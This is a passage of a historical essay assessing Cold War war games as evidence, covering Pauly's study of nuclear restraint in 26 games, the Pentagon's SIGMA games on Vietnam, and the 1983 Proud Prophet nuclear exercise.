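Some smaller findings are more reliable because they do not depend on knowing how the enemy thinks. In a later game, American, British, French and German players tested an allied agreement that divided a crisis into three stages and fixed in advance what to do in each. After two and a half days, they agreed that it had mainly led them to argue about which stage they were in instead of what to do next, on the same grounds as before. Schelling learned from other games that speed could matter more than numbers, since a platoon available within a day might achieve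 what would later take a company.

### Twenty-six games and the players' reasons

Schelling was generalising from memory about games he had helped to run. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, involving both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. In an interview with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, he said he had assembled the records from MIT, presidential archives and elsewhere. They included invitations, players' letters about what they had learned, and the organisers' after-action reports. The most valuable were a stenographer's transcripts of the debriefs.

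The transcripts leave out the speakers' names, so Pauly could often establish who had attended a game but not who had made a remark. A research assistant at MIT had added a note to one file saying that Walt Rostow had dominated the blue team so completely that it would be no exaggeration to call him the blue team. Without that note, a reader would have taken one man's opinions for a group's decision, and nobody knows how many other files needed a similar one.

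The collection is still a very useful substitute for records of real nuclear deliberations, which governments guard closely. Many of the players held or would later hold jobs in which they might advise a President on nuclear use. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, quotes one piece of Pauly's evidence that the games resembled a real crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". McNaughton had experienced both the games and the crisis, so his opinion is some evidence that they were alike, at least in how the arguments went.

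Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games, both in the BETA series of the 1960s. Pauly searched the records of the others for talk that matched five explanations of nuclear restraint from the existing literature. Ludvik reports from Pauly's tables that deterrence (fear of retaliation) came up in twelve games, practicality (no military need for nuclear weapons) in nine, reputation in eight and precedent in one. For ethics, Ludvik gives three games in one passage and two in another. A game could count under several headings. Deterrence was the only reason recorded in five games, and practicality was the only reason recorded in one, the Vietnam game SIGMA I-64.

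These totals count the games in which each argument came up. They don't measure how much it mattered. A game counts under deterrence whether the argument came up in a single remark at a debrief or took up a whole afternoon's discussion. Deterrence was the most common reason, but it appears in fewer than half of the games. Some arguments may be absent from a game's record only because pages are missing, since Pauly found the archives incomplete everywhere.

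The low figure for ethics can be read in opposite ways. Ludvik takes it as evidence against a "nuclear taboo", the theory that leaders see these weapons as morally forbidden. Pauly is more careful. He told the Berkeley interviewer that someone who thought nuclear use reprehensible might well argue that it was unnecessary, because that would be more persuasive in the basement of the Pentagon. Emery made a similar argument about RAND's players in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. This is plausible, but if players expressed moral objections as practical ones, we cannot learn how common the moral objections were by counting the arguments in the transcripts, and the transcripts cannot disprove the theory. Pauly had presented the research at Harvard under the title *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, but the summary of his later article attributes the players' reluctance to retaliation,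 reputation and the effectiveness of conventional weapons.

### When non-use needs no explanation

Ludvik admires the study, but his main complaint, a serious one, is that Pauly's online appendix describes most scenarios in only a few words. Readers need to know the situation to judge whether restraint was surprising. The first game on the list, POLEX I, is described only as a "Poland crisis". It could have been a major war between Soviet and NATO troops, or Soviet troops could have been putting down a Polish revolt while NATO looked on, as it had when they invaded Hungary in 1956. In the second case, a decision not to use nuclear weapons would need no special explanation.

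The scenario also affects the reasons players give. Its writer decides whether the enemy can retaliate and whether Blue's conventional forces are adequate, so players who cite retaliation or say that conventional forces are enough may be repeating their briefing. Ludvik points out that deterrence and practicality, the two leading explanations in the tables, are the most vulnerable to this problem.

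Ludvik also found about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON 72, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited action and doubted that anyone could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, and Ludvik would have added practicality. In DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack. Pauly called the passage ambiguous, but Ludvik thought it might also be practicality. If both changes added a game to the practicality total, it would rise from nine to eleven, almost level with deterrence, so a few coding decisions could change the order of the leading explanations. But neither example would add to the totals for ethics or precedent, and Ludvik does not suggest that the coding hid cases of nuclear use.

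The designers of DETEX had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible and to minimise the risk of using them, but the players still declined. Their restraint is much better evidence of reluctance than restraint in an undescribed Polish crisis, because the organisers had removed some of the easy reasons for holding back.

The BETA series is evidence against such reluctance. In the game that Pauly recounts, the Soviets (Red) seized West Berlin and NATO (Blue) tried to fight its way back through East Germany. When several of its divisions were pinned down, Blue used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, and Red responded in kind. The exchange stayed limited until Blue fired nuclear weapons from submarines in the Atlantic. Blue considered these part of the battle in Europe, but the control team ruled that they came from outside the theatre of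 war. Red had earlier submitted a contingency plan to answer such an attack with a strike on nuclear forces in the United States. The control team carried out the plan, Blue retaliated, and the game ended in global nuclear war.

At the debrief, Red's players said that they had been bluffing and that the organisers should have given them another chance to decide. Pauly is inclined to believe them, though he recognises that they were speaking with hindsight. Because the control team took the last step on Red's behalf, it is weak evidence of whether leaders would start an all-out war. In the Berlin games, too, teams wrote conditional plans that the control team put into effect. Blue's players, however, made their earlier decision themselves, when a conventional battle was going badly.

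Taken together, BETA and the 1961 games make it hard to defend any simple claim that officials will not cross the nuclear threshold. Both concerned Berlin, but Blue had an army trapped on the road to the city in BETA and apparently never did in Schelling's games. The players were different too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the military situation, but it is a good reason not to assume that restraint in one scenario would hold in the other.

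The later article *Nuclear Shibboleths*, in the journal *International Organization*, cites Pauly's study as part of an "impressive, if contested, body of evidence" about norms and nuclear restraint. Pauly has put many of the game reports online so that others can check them, and has said he would like somebody to rerun some of the games with the same scenarios and events. That would help with the old problem of replicating free-play games. Pauly's collection of 26 games does not solve this problem, because the scenario, the players and the organisers' rulings all changed from one game to the next.

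### Officials, students and a cartoonist

Pauly compared his senior players with undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s, and found the officials much more cautious. Ludvik considers this one of the study's most solid findings, and concludes from it that surveys of the general public are a poor guide to what decision-makers think about nuclear use.

The Pentagon once made a similar comparison by accident when it invited business executives and entertainment figures, including the cartoonist Milton Caniff, to play a war game. The organisers were surprised by how ready their guests were to use nuclear weapons. Pauly joked to the Berkeley interviewer that anyone who wants a nuclear war should invite high-school students to play, but he calls the Pentagon result only suggestive because it comes from a single game.

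Experience is a natural explanation for why the officials were more reluctant than the students. An official who has worked on military plans knows how often they go wrong, and may find it easier to imagine what follows a first strike. But officials were also playing in front of colleagues, while students had no government careers to damage by starting a nuclear war in the game. Students may also have taken the exercise less seriously. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give both groups the same scenario and vary who was watching.

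Newer evidence indicates that expertise alone does not determine officials' opinions. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports a survey experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Telling policymakers that the public supported nuclear first use against a non-nuclear enemy made them significantly more willing to endorse it. Although a survey answer is even further from a real decision than a move in a game, the result suggests that officials' caution depends partly on what they think others will approve of, and the others in a Pentagon war game are a fairly select group.

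### Restraint with nothing at stake

Pauly was surprised to find so little nuclear use in the games. The players could have fired a weapon just to see what happened, without killing anyone. Officials who hesitate to use imaginary weapons might hesitate even more to use real ones.

Real danger can make leaders more careful, but it can also give them reasons to use nuclear weapons. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to destroy his own may be afraid to wait, and one whose army is being overrun may be desperate to save it. Players in a game face neither danger, so they feel less of the fear that might lead someone to start a nuclear war, as well as less fear of starting one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the restraint in the Berlin games could overstate or understate what leaders would show in a real crisis.

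The players also had something to lose. Schelling told the Harvard group that he had never seen people so engaged in an imaginary situation. They believed they had good judgement in a crisis and felt that their pride, and sometimes their reputations, depended on proving it. In one Vietnam scenario, a player suggested dropping a single nuclear weapon to give the North Vietnamese a reason to quit, as he thought had happened with Japan in 1945. According to the transcript, the room laughed and nobody took his side.

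Pauly's category of reputation includes both the worry that the United States would become known as the country that turned to nuclear weapons and the worry that a player would become known as the person who brought up the option. The first is a judgement about the imagined world, while the second could be about the other people in the room. A study that counted them separately would be more informative. The second worry is partly realistic, because advisers in a real crisis also have colleagues and reputations, but the balance of incentives is different in a game. Schelling's players dreaded both backing down and going to war, but neither outcome would affect the real West Berlin, whereas a player who had shown himself reckless would still have to work with the same colleagues.

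Schelling told the Harvard group that he would never want a President to take part in a game, because people would be watching to see what the President would do in a crisis and the President would be wondering how he looked. In the autumn of 1963, however, a President had seemed likely to play. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had just played in a game on insurgency and offered to speak to his brother about a two-day exercise on crisis management and nuclear alerts. President Kennedy was killed three weeks later, before he could play.

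## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1962 to 1967

Historians can check the SIGMA games against the Vietnam War, which they cannot do for Schelling's Berlin games because no war over Berlin took place. The Pentagon ran the SIGMA games between 1962 and 1967, while the US government was deciding whether and how to fight in Southeast Asia. In the two best-known games, both played in 1964, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam back down. President Johnson began a bombing campaign in March 1965, and it also failed. The games now have a reputation for accurate prediction, which they only partly deserve.

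The Joint War Games Agency, part of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services), organised the series. According to Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, almost a thousand hours of work went into each game. Most Pentagon games of the time dealt with military campaigns, but the agency wanted to see how politics, economics and diplomacy would affect the military options. The 1962 game began with a crisis in Laos and spread to Vietnam. Its red team said afterwards that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", and that Blue had seemed to want only to avoid losing.

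By 1964 the organisers had a specific proposal to test. Walt Rostow, who had helped bring about the Berlin games, now ran policy planning at the State Department. He argued that bombing North Vietnam, or credibly threatening to, would make it stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. He thought the North's leaders would not want to lose the country's new industry and would fear becoming dependent on China. Twelve officials from several agencies studied the idea and reported on 1 March that it would probably not work. Their report did not slow the planning, and a month later the organisers put much the same question to the players of a war game.

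### SIGMA I-64

The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April. The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about fifteen players, free adjudication and only two moves. Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow China. Most of the players were lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank, but some of their superiors also took part. Bundy (1964), the national security adviser, accepted an invitation in his *Letter from McGeorge Bundy to Maxwell D. Taylor* and put one of his staff on the Yellow team.

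The scenario opened on 15 June 1964 with the capture of an American airman, which exposed a war that the United States had been fighting largely in secret. Blue escalated against the North. Red responded by sending more troops into the South, where Blue's already bad position worsened. Red also tried to win over world opinion. The Hoover Institution reconstructed one such effort for a panel discussion, *To War or Not to War* (2024). On 22 July of the game's calendar, the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh flew to New York in peasant dress and showed the United Nations photographs of dead women and children, some of them faked.

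Harold Ford, a CIA officer, played in the game and described its ending in a history of Vietnam policymaking that the CIA later published. Blue had two options left, and the players disliked both. It could attack the North on a much larger scale, which might bring China into the war as had happened in Korea, or start to withdraw and lose credibility with its allies.

The agency's conclusion about air power depended partly on an estimate that the Viet Cong needed only fifteen tons of supplies a day from the North. Players can't discover a number like that by playing, so it must have come from intelligence. If it was right, anybody could have worked out without a game that bombing roads and bridges would do little to the insurgency.

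Ford and a CIA colleague were worried enough to send their director, John McCone, a critique. They thought it "highly dubious" that attacking the North would save the South, since the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South. They also complained that the game seriously underestimated how hostile Congress, the public and foreign governments would be. The final report did warn that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public.

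### SIGMA II-64

In August 1964, after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, Johnson ordered a single round of air strikes on North Vietnam, and Congress authorised him to use force. The agency ran its second game of the year in mid-September, with far more senior players. Each side had a policy team, which took the main decisions, and an action team, which prepared them. Blue's players included Bundy, Joint Chiefs chairman General Earle Wheeler and air force head General Curtis LeMay. The Pentagon official Harry Rowen played Ho Chi Minh. Bundy had to leave during the game because of a real coup attempt in Saigon.

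The organisers wrote a history of the next seven months to bring the players up to the starting date, 12 April 1965. In it, three brigades of North Vietnamese regulars entered the South and the Viet Cong set up a provisional government. On 26 February the President sent a Marine force to Vietnam, ordered a permanent base at Da Nang and expanded the air war. By April there were riots in South Vietnam, and its government was close to falling.

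Blue opened with a partial mobilisation. It sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, and three more divisions to Thailand. Red avoided a direct fight and worked to undermine the governments in Saigon and Bangkok, while the Viet Cong shelled American airfields and a Chinese division moved into North Vietnam. Blue then called up another six divisions and launched an air offensive. The control team ruled that the offensive had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the original list. Red improved its air defences and publicised the damage.

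In the second session Blue mined the harbour at Haiphong and destroyed the North's only machine-tool plant, but North Vietnamese troops kept moving south. In late May, on the game's calendar, they or their allies ambushed and overran an American battalion in Laos. When play stopped on 17 September, American forces faced a Chinese division in northern Laos. Blue had begun bombing targets in China and was planning to land troops in North Vietnam. The CIA history calls the outcome a stalemate.

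In the critique session after one of the games, a player, probably LeMay, said that the United States should bomb North Vietnam into the Stone Age. But Robert Myers, a CIA officer who had played in the September game, wrote afterwards that bombing would have only a limited effect and that sending as many as five American divisions would not change much either.

### The later games

The agency played *SIGMA II-65* from 26 to 30 July 1965, with middle-ranking players. Blue proposed sending about 250,000 more troops to South Vietnam. On the third day of the game, the real President Johnson announced that he was sending more troops. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for several hours afterwards but got thirty minutes. The game's director complained about this in three paragraphs of the final report.

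The last games, in 1966 and 1967, concentrated on negotiating an end to the war. *SIGMA I-66 Game Documentation* records a game for senior officials in September 1966. In the scenario, famine and military losses had weakened North Vietnam so much that it would agree to reduce the fighting. Even so, the game ended with 100,000 Viet Cong still in the South. Blue and the control team argued over how bombing might bring about a truce, and the control team thought American public opinion could matter more than Blue had allowed.

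### Nuclear weapons and the fear of China

Nobody used nuclear weapons in either of the 1964 games. Pauly found that the players in SIGMA I-64 saw no military need for them. This is easy to believe, since Blue was fighting small units of guerrillas who lived among the people it was trying to protect.

The organisers of SIGMA II-64 asked Blue's policy team to consider nuclear use. The American commander in the Pacific requested authority to use tactical nuclear weapons in extreme cases but did not get it. During the first session, however, the control team barred Blue from using nuclear weapons and Red from sending Chinese troops into the war. The absence of nuclear use in that session therefore reflects the organisers' decision rather than the players'. Red still exploited the issue by leaking to the world's press that the Americans might use nuclear weapons.

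The question came up again once Blue was fighting near the Chinese border. Its players disagreed over whether to use nuclear weapons against targets in China, including nuclear facilities. This disagreement is more informative than the overall result because it shows that some very senior officials would at least consider a nuclear attack on China, which tested its first bomb the following month.

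Fear of China made players reluctant to attack the North too heavily, because Chinese troops might then cross the border in large numbers, as they had in Korea. But a Chinese invasion was also the main situation in which American officials could imagine needing nuclear weapons, both in the games and outside them. According to the CIA history, a State Department scenario from May 1964 suggested considering nuclear weapons if China entered the war in force. That November William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, quietly asked two colleagues whether the United States might have to choose between defeat on the ground and using tactical nuclear weapons. He thought using them would be catastrophic, and his working group did not pursue the question.

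North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, so the SIGMA players were mostly considering whether to use them against an enemy that could not retaliate with its own. Even if the games had matched the Vietnam War perfectly, that would not show how well games represent an exchange between two nuclear powers.

### How much the games got right

The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting the dates of the bombing campaign and the Marine landing, the eventual need for 500,000 troops, and the discontent at home. To assess this claim, we need to separate the players' moves from the events the organisers wrote into the scenario.

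| Event in the games | Where it came from | How specific it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing fails to make North Vietnam give up | Red's moves and the control team's rulings | A clear outcome, but no date | The campaign of 1965 to 1968 failed to do so |
| More North Vietnamese troops enter the South | Red's response to bombing in SIGMA I-64 | An event with a stated cause | The troops came, but Hanoi had probably decided to send them before the bombing |
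| The enemy captures an American airman | Opening scenario of SIGMA I-64 | 15 June 1964 | Communist forces captured a navy pilot in Laos on 6 June |
| The President sends Marines to Vietnam | Opening scenario of SIGMA II-64 | 26 February 1965 | Marines landed on 8 March |
| The United States expands the air war | Opening scenario of SIGMA II-64 | 26 February 1965, with further raids on 2 April | The sustained campaign began on 2 March |
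| The United States commits 500,000 troops | Apparently a projection | A number, after five years of war | Troop levels came close to this by the end of 1967 |
| Ho Chi Minh addresses the United Nations | An update in SIGMA I-64 | 22 July 1964 | He never did |
| The United States mobilises for the war | Blue's moves in SIGMA II-64 | April 1965, with six extra divisions | Johnson expanded the war in July 1965 without calling up the reserves |
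| American forces bomb China and confront its army in Laos | Moves in SIGMA II-64 | Named places, within weeks | Neither happened |

The Marine landing is the most famous match between the game and the war. The organisers had written the decision, dated 26 February, into the game's background. No player can have made it, because play began on 12 April. The CIA history nevertheless attributes it to the officer playing the President and takes it as early confirmation of the game's realism. The usual comparison also sets the date of an order in the game beside the date real Marines came ashore, which *U.S. Marines in Vietnam* (Shulimson and Johnson, 1978) gives as 8 March.

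It was still a good guess, but it can be explained. The game resembled the war partly because the same officials were planning both. The organisers had access to people drawing up the real contingency plans, and Blue's opening moves followed those plans closely. It was also clear in Washington that Johnson wanted to keep Vietnam out of the news until the November 1964 election, which made the first months of 1965 a natural time for escalation.

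The figure of 500,000 troops is harder to trace. The blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes the historian H. R. McMaster, who writes that the game ended with that many American troops in South Vietnam after five years of fighting. Yet one official objection to SIGMA I-64 was that it covered only sixty days, and the recorded play in SIGMA II-64 runs from mid-April to shortly after late May. Since neither game played out five years of fighting, somebody must have extrapolated from the play, and that reasoning would have to be examined separately.

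The players also deserve less credit than it seems for the forecast of discontent at home, because the people who foresaw it were criticising how the games had treated it. Ford and his colleague objected in 1964 that SIGMA I had made too little of public opinion, and the control team made a similar objection in 1966.

The games' most serious error was war with China, although the fear was not foolish. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam from 1965, but its army never fought American ground forces there, and the United States did not bomb China as Blue had. George Ball, the under secretary of state, was right to doubt the bombing but made the same mistake about China. He later warned in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* that sustained bombing would more than likely lead to war with China.

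The most important result for policy was that bombing would not make Hanoi give up. On this question the players did better than the government's official forecasters. An intelligence estimate of 9 October 1964, three weeks after SIGMA II, said that gradually increasing air attacks would probably lead North Vietnam to suspend its military attacks for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected North Vietnam's attacks to increase. The bureau was right, as were the twelve officials who had reported in March, and both groups had reached their view through ordinary analysis. The games supported a good argument that was already available, so only part of the credit belongs to them.

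### The critics' case

LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to air power. Bundy thought the conclusion "too harsh". Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the games emphasized human emotions too much and rational calculations of damage too little. The course of the war has made these objections look weaker, but they deserve an answer that does not depend on hindsight.

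LeMay was wrong if he meant that the control team had understated what bombs could destroy, since in SIGMA II-64 it credited Blue with hitting every target on the list. The dispute was about what that destruction would achieve. LeMay believed that the shock would break North Vietnam's will if the bombing came all at once, and he proposed a sixteen-day campaign. The historian Mark Moyar made a similar point on the Hoover Institution panel, saying that the games mostly tested graduated pressure and would have been more useful if they had also explored heavier bombing and an invasion of the North. SIGMA II ended while Blue was still planning its landings, so the game did not test the effects of an invasion.

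Moyar thinks the heavy bombing of 1972, after which North Vietnam signed a peace agreement, supports the Joint Chiefs. By then the United States was withdrawing and had begun a reconciliation with China, so 1972 is a poor test of what the same bombing would have achieved in 1965. But his complaint about the design is fair, because a bombing plan's failure in a game is a reason to doubt that plan, and LeMay was proposing a different one.

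McNamara was wrong to think that calculations of damage could replace a judgement about North Vietnam's will to fight, which decided the outcome. But a war game could not measure that will either. The red team's leaders were American officials in a Pentagon basement who lost nothing by deciding to endure another month of bombing, so they may have been stubborn for reasons unrelated to North Vietnam. Red teams in the Berlin games had the opposite bias and were too cautious to start a fight. In *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Kempster (1985) reports that Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team and made it clear that he would not have given in. Schneider instead names McNaughton and William Sullivan, a State Department official, as red players in SIGMA I-64, but in either account Americans were judging Hanoi's resolve.

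The control team's opinions mattered just as much. In SIGMA II-64, players read in an update dated 15 April that officials had looked for signs of Hanoi halting its offensive after air strikes on 2 April and had found none, and that Viet Cong activity had increased immediately. Those strikes took place before the players' first move, so the organisers appear to have written both the strikes and their failure. The players then bombed more heavily, and the same organisers gave them a similar result.

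Schneider thinks some of these assumptions came from research. RAND had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and found them highly motivated, and she says officials who commissioned or heard about the study later played Red and influenced the control team. This would give the games more basis in evidence, but the findings can hardly have shaped the April game. Mai Elliott, who wrote a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, said on the same panel that the results were briefed after the Gulf of Tonkin attacks in August. They may still have affected the September game.

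So the critics were largely right that the result came from the games' assumptions, though those assumptions proved largely accurate about Vietnam. Schneider herself says that the organisers "hunched in the correct direction" on Viet Cong will and public opinion, and that a hundred more runs might have led to very different outcomes. She and Ganz are impressed that the series kept reaching the same conclusion despite changes in players and scenarios. But the same agency organised the games, Blue kept trying similar strategies, and most scenarios assumed that neighbouring countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did. The agreement between the games is therefore little additional evidence, as with RAND's three European crises.

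### What officials did with the results

Ball made the best-documented use of a SIGMA game. At the end of May 1964 he sent Secretary of State Dean Rusk a list of questions to raise at a conference on the war. In the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to the Secretary*, he asked why the government was considering air action against the North when a recent war game had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". He had already raised this with others, who told him the game was crudely played and sixty days was too short.

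Those were reasonable replies to the word "demonstrated", since two moves by American players cannot demonstrate how North Vietnam would respond to years of bombing. But Ball's better argument was that the game had revealed serious disadvantages and nobody had applied those lessons to the plans. Finding such a flaw doesn't require a forecast. If Red can answer bombing by sending more troops south, a planner should be able to explain what the United States would do next. The CIA history found no sign that Rusk replied or that the result received any other high-level attention.

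Schneider and Ganz say that the games also reduced McCone's confidence in bombing. If so, the effect was slow. In late May 1964, after receiving Ford's critique, McCone was arguing that air attacks on the North might be decisive. He attended one session of SIGMA II, and a former assistant recalled that he "hated all war games" and went only because other senior people would be there.

Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that McNamara passed any results on to President Johnson. Kempster writes that the President "probably" read them, citing Robert Johnson, the official who had led the group of twelve. The presidential library holds a file of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIGMA I-‘66, Game Documentation* (1966), so papers from at least one later game reached the White House, but this does not show whether the President read them.

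Some of the neglect may have been deliberate. William Bundy later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the President to act before the election. Schneider suspects that the games served the same purpose by keeping the Joint Chiefs busy. That would explain why the Pentagon kept running games with such important players and then disregarded the results, but Bundy was talking about the planning in general, so Schneider's explanation remains a hypothesis.

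A conventional policy paper warning against escalation had no more effect than the games. In October 1964 Ball, one of the most senior people in the State Department, wrote a long memorandum against escalation, citing the conclusions of Robert Johnson's group. It went to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy. Ball recalled in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive for American diplomats, that McNamara "treated it like a poisonous snake".

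A president who believed the games might not have stayed out of Vietnam. On 30 December 1964 Johnson told his ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He already accepted the main finding of SIGMA, and he took it as a reason to consider more troops on the ground. The games gave good reasons to doubt the bombing plan but did not supply an alternative. The players in SIGMA I-64 were left with a choice between a larger war and a humiliating retreat, and Robert Johnson's group could not suggest a strategy that would prevent a communist victory either.

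A fair assessment of the SIGMA games as evidence has to rest on what an official could have checked in 1964, not on whether anyone listened or how the war turned out. If North Vietnam had given in after three months of bombing, historians would now cite SIGMA I-64 as an example of how games mislead, and LeMay's complaint about air power would look perceptive, yet the game would still have had the same two moves and the same Americans playing Red. An official in 1964 could have asked intelligence analysts about the fifteen tons of supplies and asked the planners what they would do if Hanoi fought on. The players were right about how long Hanoi would hold out, but their confidence on that point should have counted for very little because he had no way to check it.

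## Proud Prophet, 1983

The Pentagon played Proud Prophet, a much larger game than the SIGMA games, in 1983. Historians can often work out which events in the SIGMA games the players caused and which ones the organisers wrote, but they can hardly do this for Proud Prophet. The US government released the after-action report in December 2012 with almost the whole chapter on the course of play blacked out. The famous part of the story, in which a few small nuclear shells led to a general nuclear war and half a billion deaths, comes from participants who described it decades later.

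Most of the testimony comes from two participants. Phillip Karber, a defence analyst, helped create and run the game and described it in a 2022 interview. Paul Bracken moved among the teams as the game's chronicler and wrote about it in his 2012 book *The Second Nuclear Age*. The journalist William Langewiesche retold the story in the *New York Times* in 2024. Frank Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official, drew on all three in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. (He is not the William Jones who designed RAND's games.) Where these four accounts agree, they should not count as four independent sources.

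### What the after-action report establishes

The National Defense University, the Pentagon's college for senior officers and officials, produced the report in 1984. It records more than 200 participants and twelve days of play over seven weeks. The participants came from the Joint Staff, the CIA, the State Department, all the armed services and the commands that would have run a world war, including Strategic Air Command, the European and Atlantic commands, and the organisations that moved troops by air and sea.

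The report also lists the game's objectives. The organisers wanted players to face decisions under a growing but ambiguous threat, become familiar with possible triggers of war and take part in the decisions of a global conflict. They wanted to explore the risks and benefits of escalating with conventional weapons, see how early decisions affected a long war and find opportunities for ending one.

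These are mostly teaching aims, and several of them required a war. If the red team had stayed behind its border, as Schelling's red teams did over Berlin, nobody would have practised running a global conflict. The outbreak of war in Proud Prophet is therefore no evidence that war was likely in 1983. The last objective matters most for nuclear strategy, but the released text does not give the findings on it. A disclaimer also describes the findings as tentative.

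The released pages also contain Red's strategic plan, including its plan for deceiving the West, and the names of the models the organisers used. They are therefore good evidence of how the organisers built the game, but they do not show who fired first, at what, or why.

### The war as participants describe it

According to the testimony, the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, secretly made the most important American decisions. Schelling met him in November 1981 to discuss a game that would test the existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Weinberger agreed to play, but worried that the other players would behave differently if they knew he was playing, and that a leak would alarm Moscow. So Karber stood in for him, and a retired air force general, Ray Sitton, stood in for General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Karber went to the Pentagon each morning,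 or telephoned, to get their decisions. Schelling directed the control team.

This arrangement dealt with Schelling's old worry that a President in a game would think about how he looked to the people watching. Wheeler had played in SIGMA II-64 as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, so some retellings are wrong to call Proud Prophet the first war game to include a chairman as well as the first to include a secretary of defense. Weinberger's part is still the best reason to take the game seriously, because he might really have had to advise on nuclear use, though the real order would have had to come from President Reagan.

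The table sets out the sequence of events and the accounts that carry each step.

| Stage | What happened | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Soviet forces mobilise under cover of a huge training exercise | Langewiesche |
| Biological attack | Red secretly attacks Bonn, the West German capital. NATO takes four days to identify the source, then moves to defend the border | Karber, Langewiesche |
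| Conventional war | Red attacks. NATO holds in the south and centre but gives ground in the north | Karber, Langewiesche |
| Chemical attack | Red hits NATO air bases to reduce the number of flights against its tanks | Karber, Langewiesche |
| First nuclear use | Weinberger authorises nuclear artillery to stop a breakthrough | Langewiesche, War Room; only Langewiesche gives the number (eleven shells, each under a kiloton) and the date (the fifth day) |
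| Reply in kind | Red fires nuclear artillery, and the front stabilises | Langewiesche, War Room |
| Strikes behind the front | Both sides use larger weapons against airfields, ports and bridges | Langewiesche, War Room |
| Strategic weapons | High-yield warheads hit military targets in Europe, including the Soviet naval base at Baltiysk, and destroy nearby cities. Strikes spread to Alaska, Hawaii and Asia | Langewiesche, War Room |
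| General nuclear response | Weinberger orders massive strikes | War Room |
| Deaths | Half a billion people die in the exchanges, and at least as many afterwards from radiation and starvation | Bracken; War Room repeats the first figure |

The accounts disagree about how badly NATO was losing when Weinberger fired nuclear weapons. Langewiesche puts Soviet troops near Hamburg, about fifty kilometres from the East German border, so in his account NATO used the weapons early in a retreat. The War Room article puts the weak part of the front several hundred kilometres further west, near the Dutch-Belgian border, which suggests that NATO had already lost much of northern Germany.

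Frank Jones also writes that the European part of the Soviet Union was still untouched when Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response, but he lists Baltiysk and an air base near Kaliningrad, both on Soviet soil, among the earlier targets. Langewiesche also reports strikes on Belarus and the Baltic republics, which were then part of the Soviet Union. The discrepancy matters because a Soviet government might have tolerated nuclear explosions in Poland for longer than explosions at home.

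A more important disagreement is over how Red responded to limited nuclear use. In War Room's summary of Karber's view, the Soviets responded with massive retaliation. In the detailed sequence, Red answered artillery with artillery, and the violence grew over about a week. In Langewiesche's account, restraint seemed for a while as if it might last. The last step was Weinberger's. If Red had answered eleven shells with an all-out attack, limited use would have failed immediately. In the slower version, both sides had several days in which to stop. The testimony mentions only one attempt, in which they used a hotline to explain that their strikes were limited, and neither side believed the other.

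The death toll of about half a billion should also be read carefully. Europe outside the Soviet Union had roughly that many inhabitants in 1983, so strikes on European targets alone could have killed that many only by killing nearly everyone there. The toll must include many deaths from the final exchange, the stage that participants describe in the least detail. The number also comes from the game's damage calculations, not from any player's decision.

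The same calculations may have affected the play. According to Langewiesche, both sides aimed at military targets, and the destruction of cities was a side effect. A team that learns Hamburg has been destroyed can't see what the enemy was aiming at, and may conclude that the enemy has started attacking cities. If the organisers' model overstated the damage around military targets, it would have made restrained strikes look like attacks on cities.

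Later retellings have changed the number of games. *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end*, a post on the blog a sibilant intake of breath, describes a set of scenarios, some with NATO and some without, and some opening with an American first strike. The after-action report records only one game, though the organisers ran a test simulation and a mobilisation game beforehand, which may have caused the confusion. The number matters because a series of different nuclear wars that all ended in catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than one.

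### Soviet doctrine, played by Americans

Red's players were Pentagon staff, intelligence analysts and others, and they followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The released strategic plan, which gives an idea of that understanding, lists fourteen principles, including patience, avoiding wars on two fronts and using terror so that people will greet their conquest with relief. Red was also to use peace talks and truces to regroup and deceive the enemy, and to accept compromises as the basis for new demands.

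Those two principles bear on the game's best-known result. Bracken reports that American officials had assumed the Soviets would stop and accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but that the Red team did not. A team that regards a truce as a chance to regroup has little reason to treat one as the end of the war. If Blue's players had the same picture of the Soviet Union, they had little reason to believe Red's messages on the hotline either. The mistrust that participants remember discovering may have been partly an assumption that both teams brought to the game. The messages would help to settle this if the government released them.

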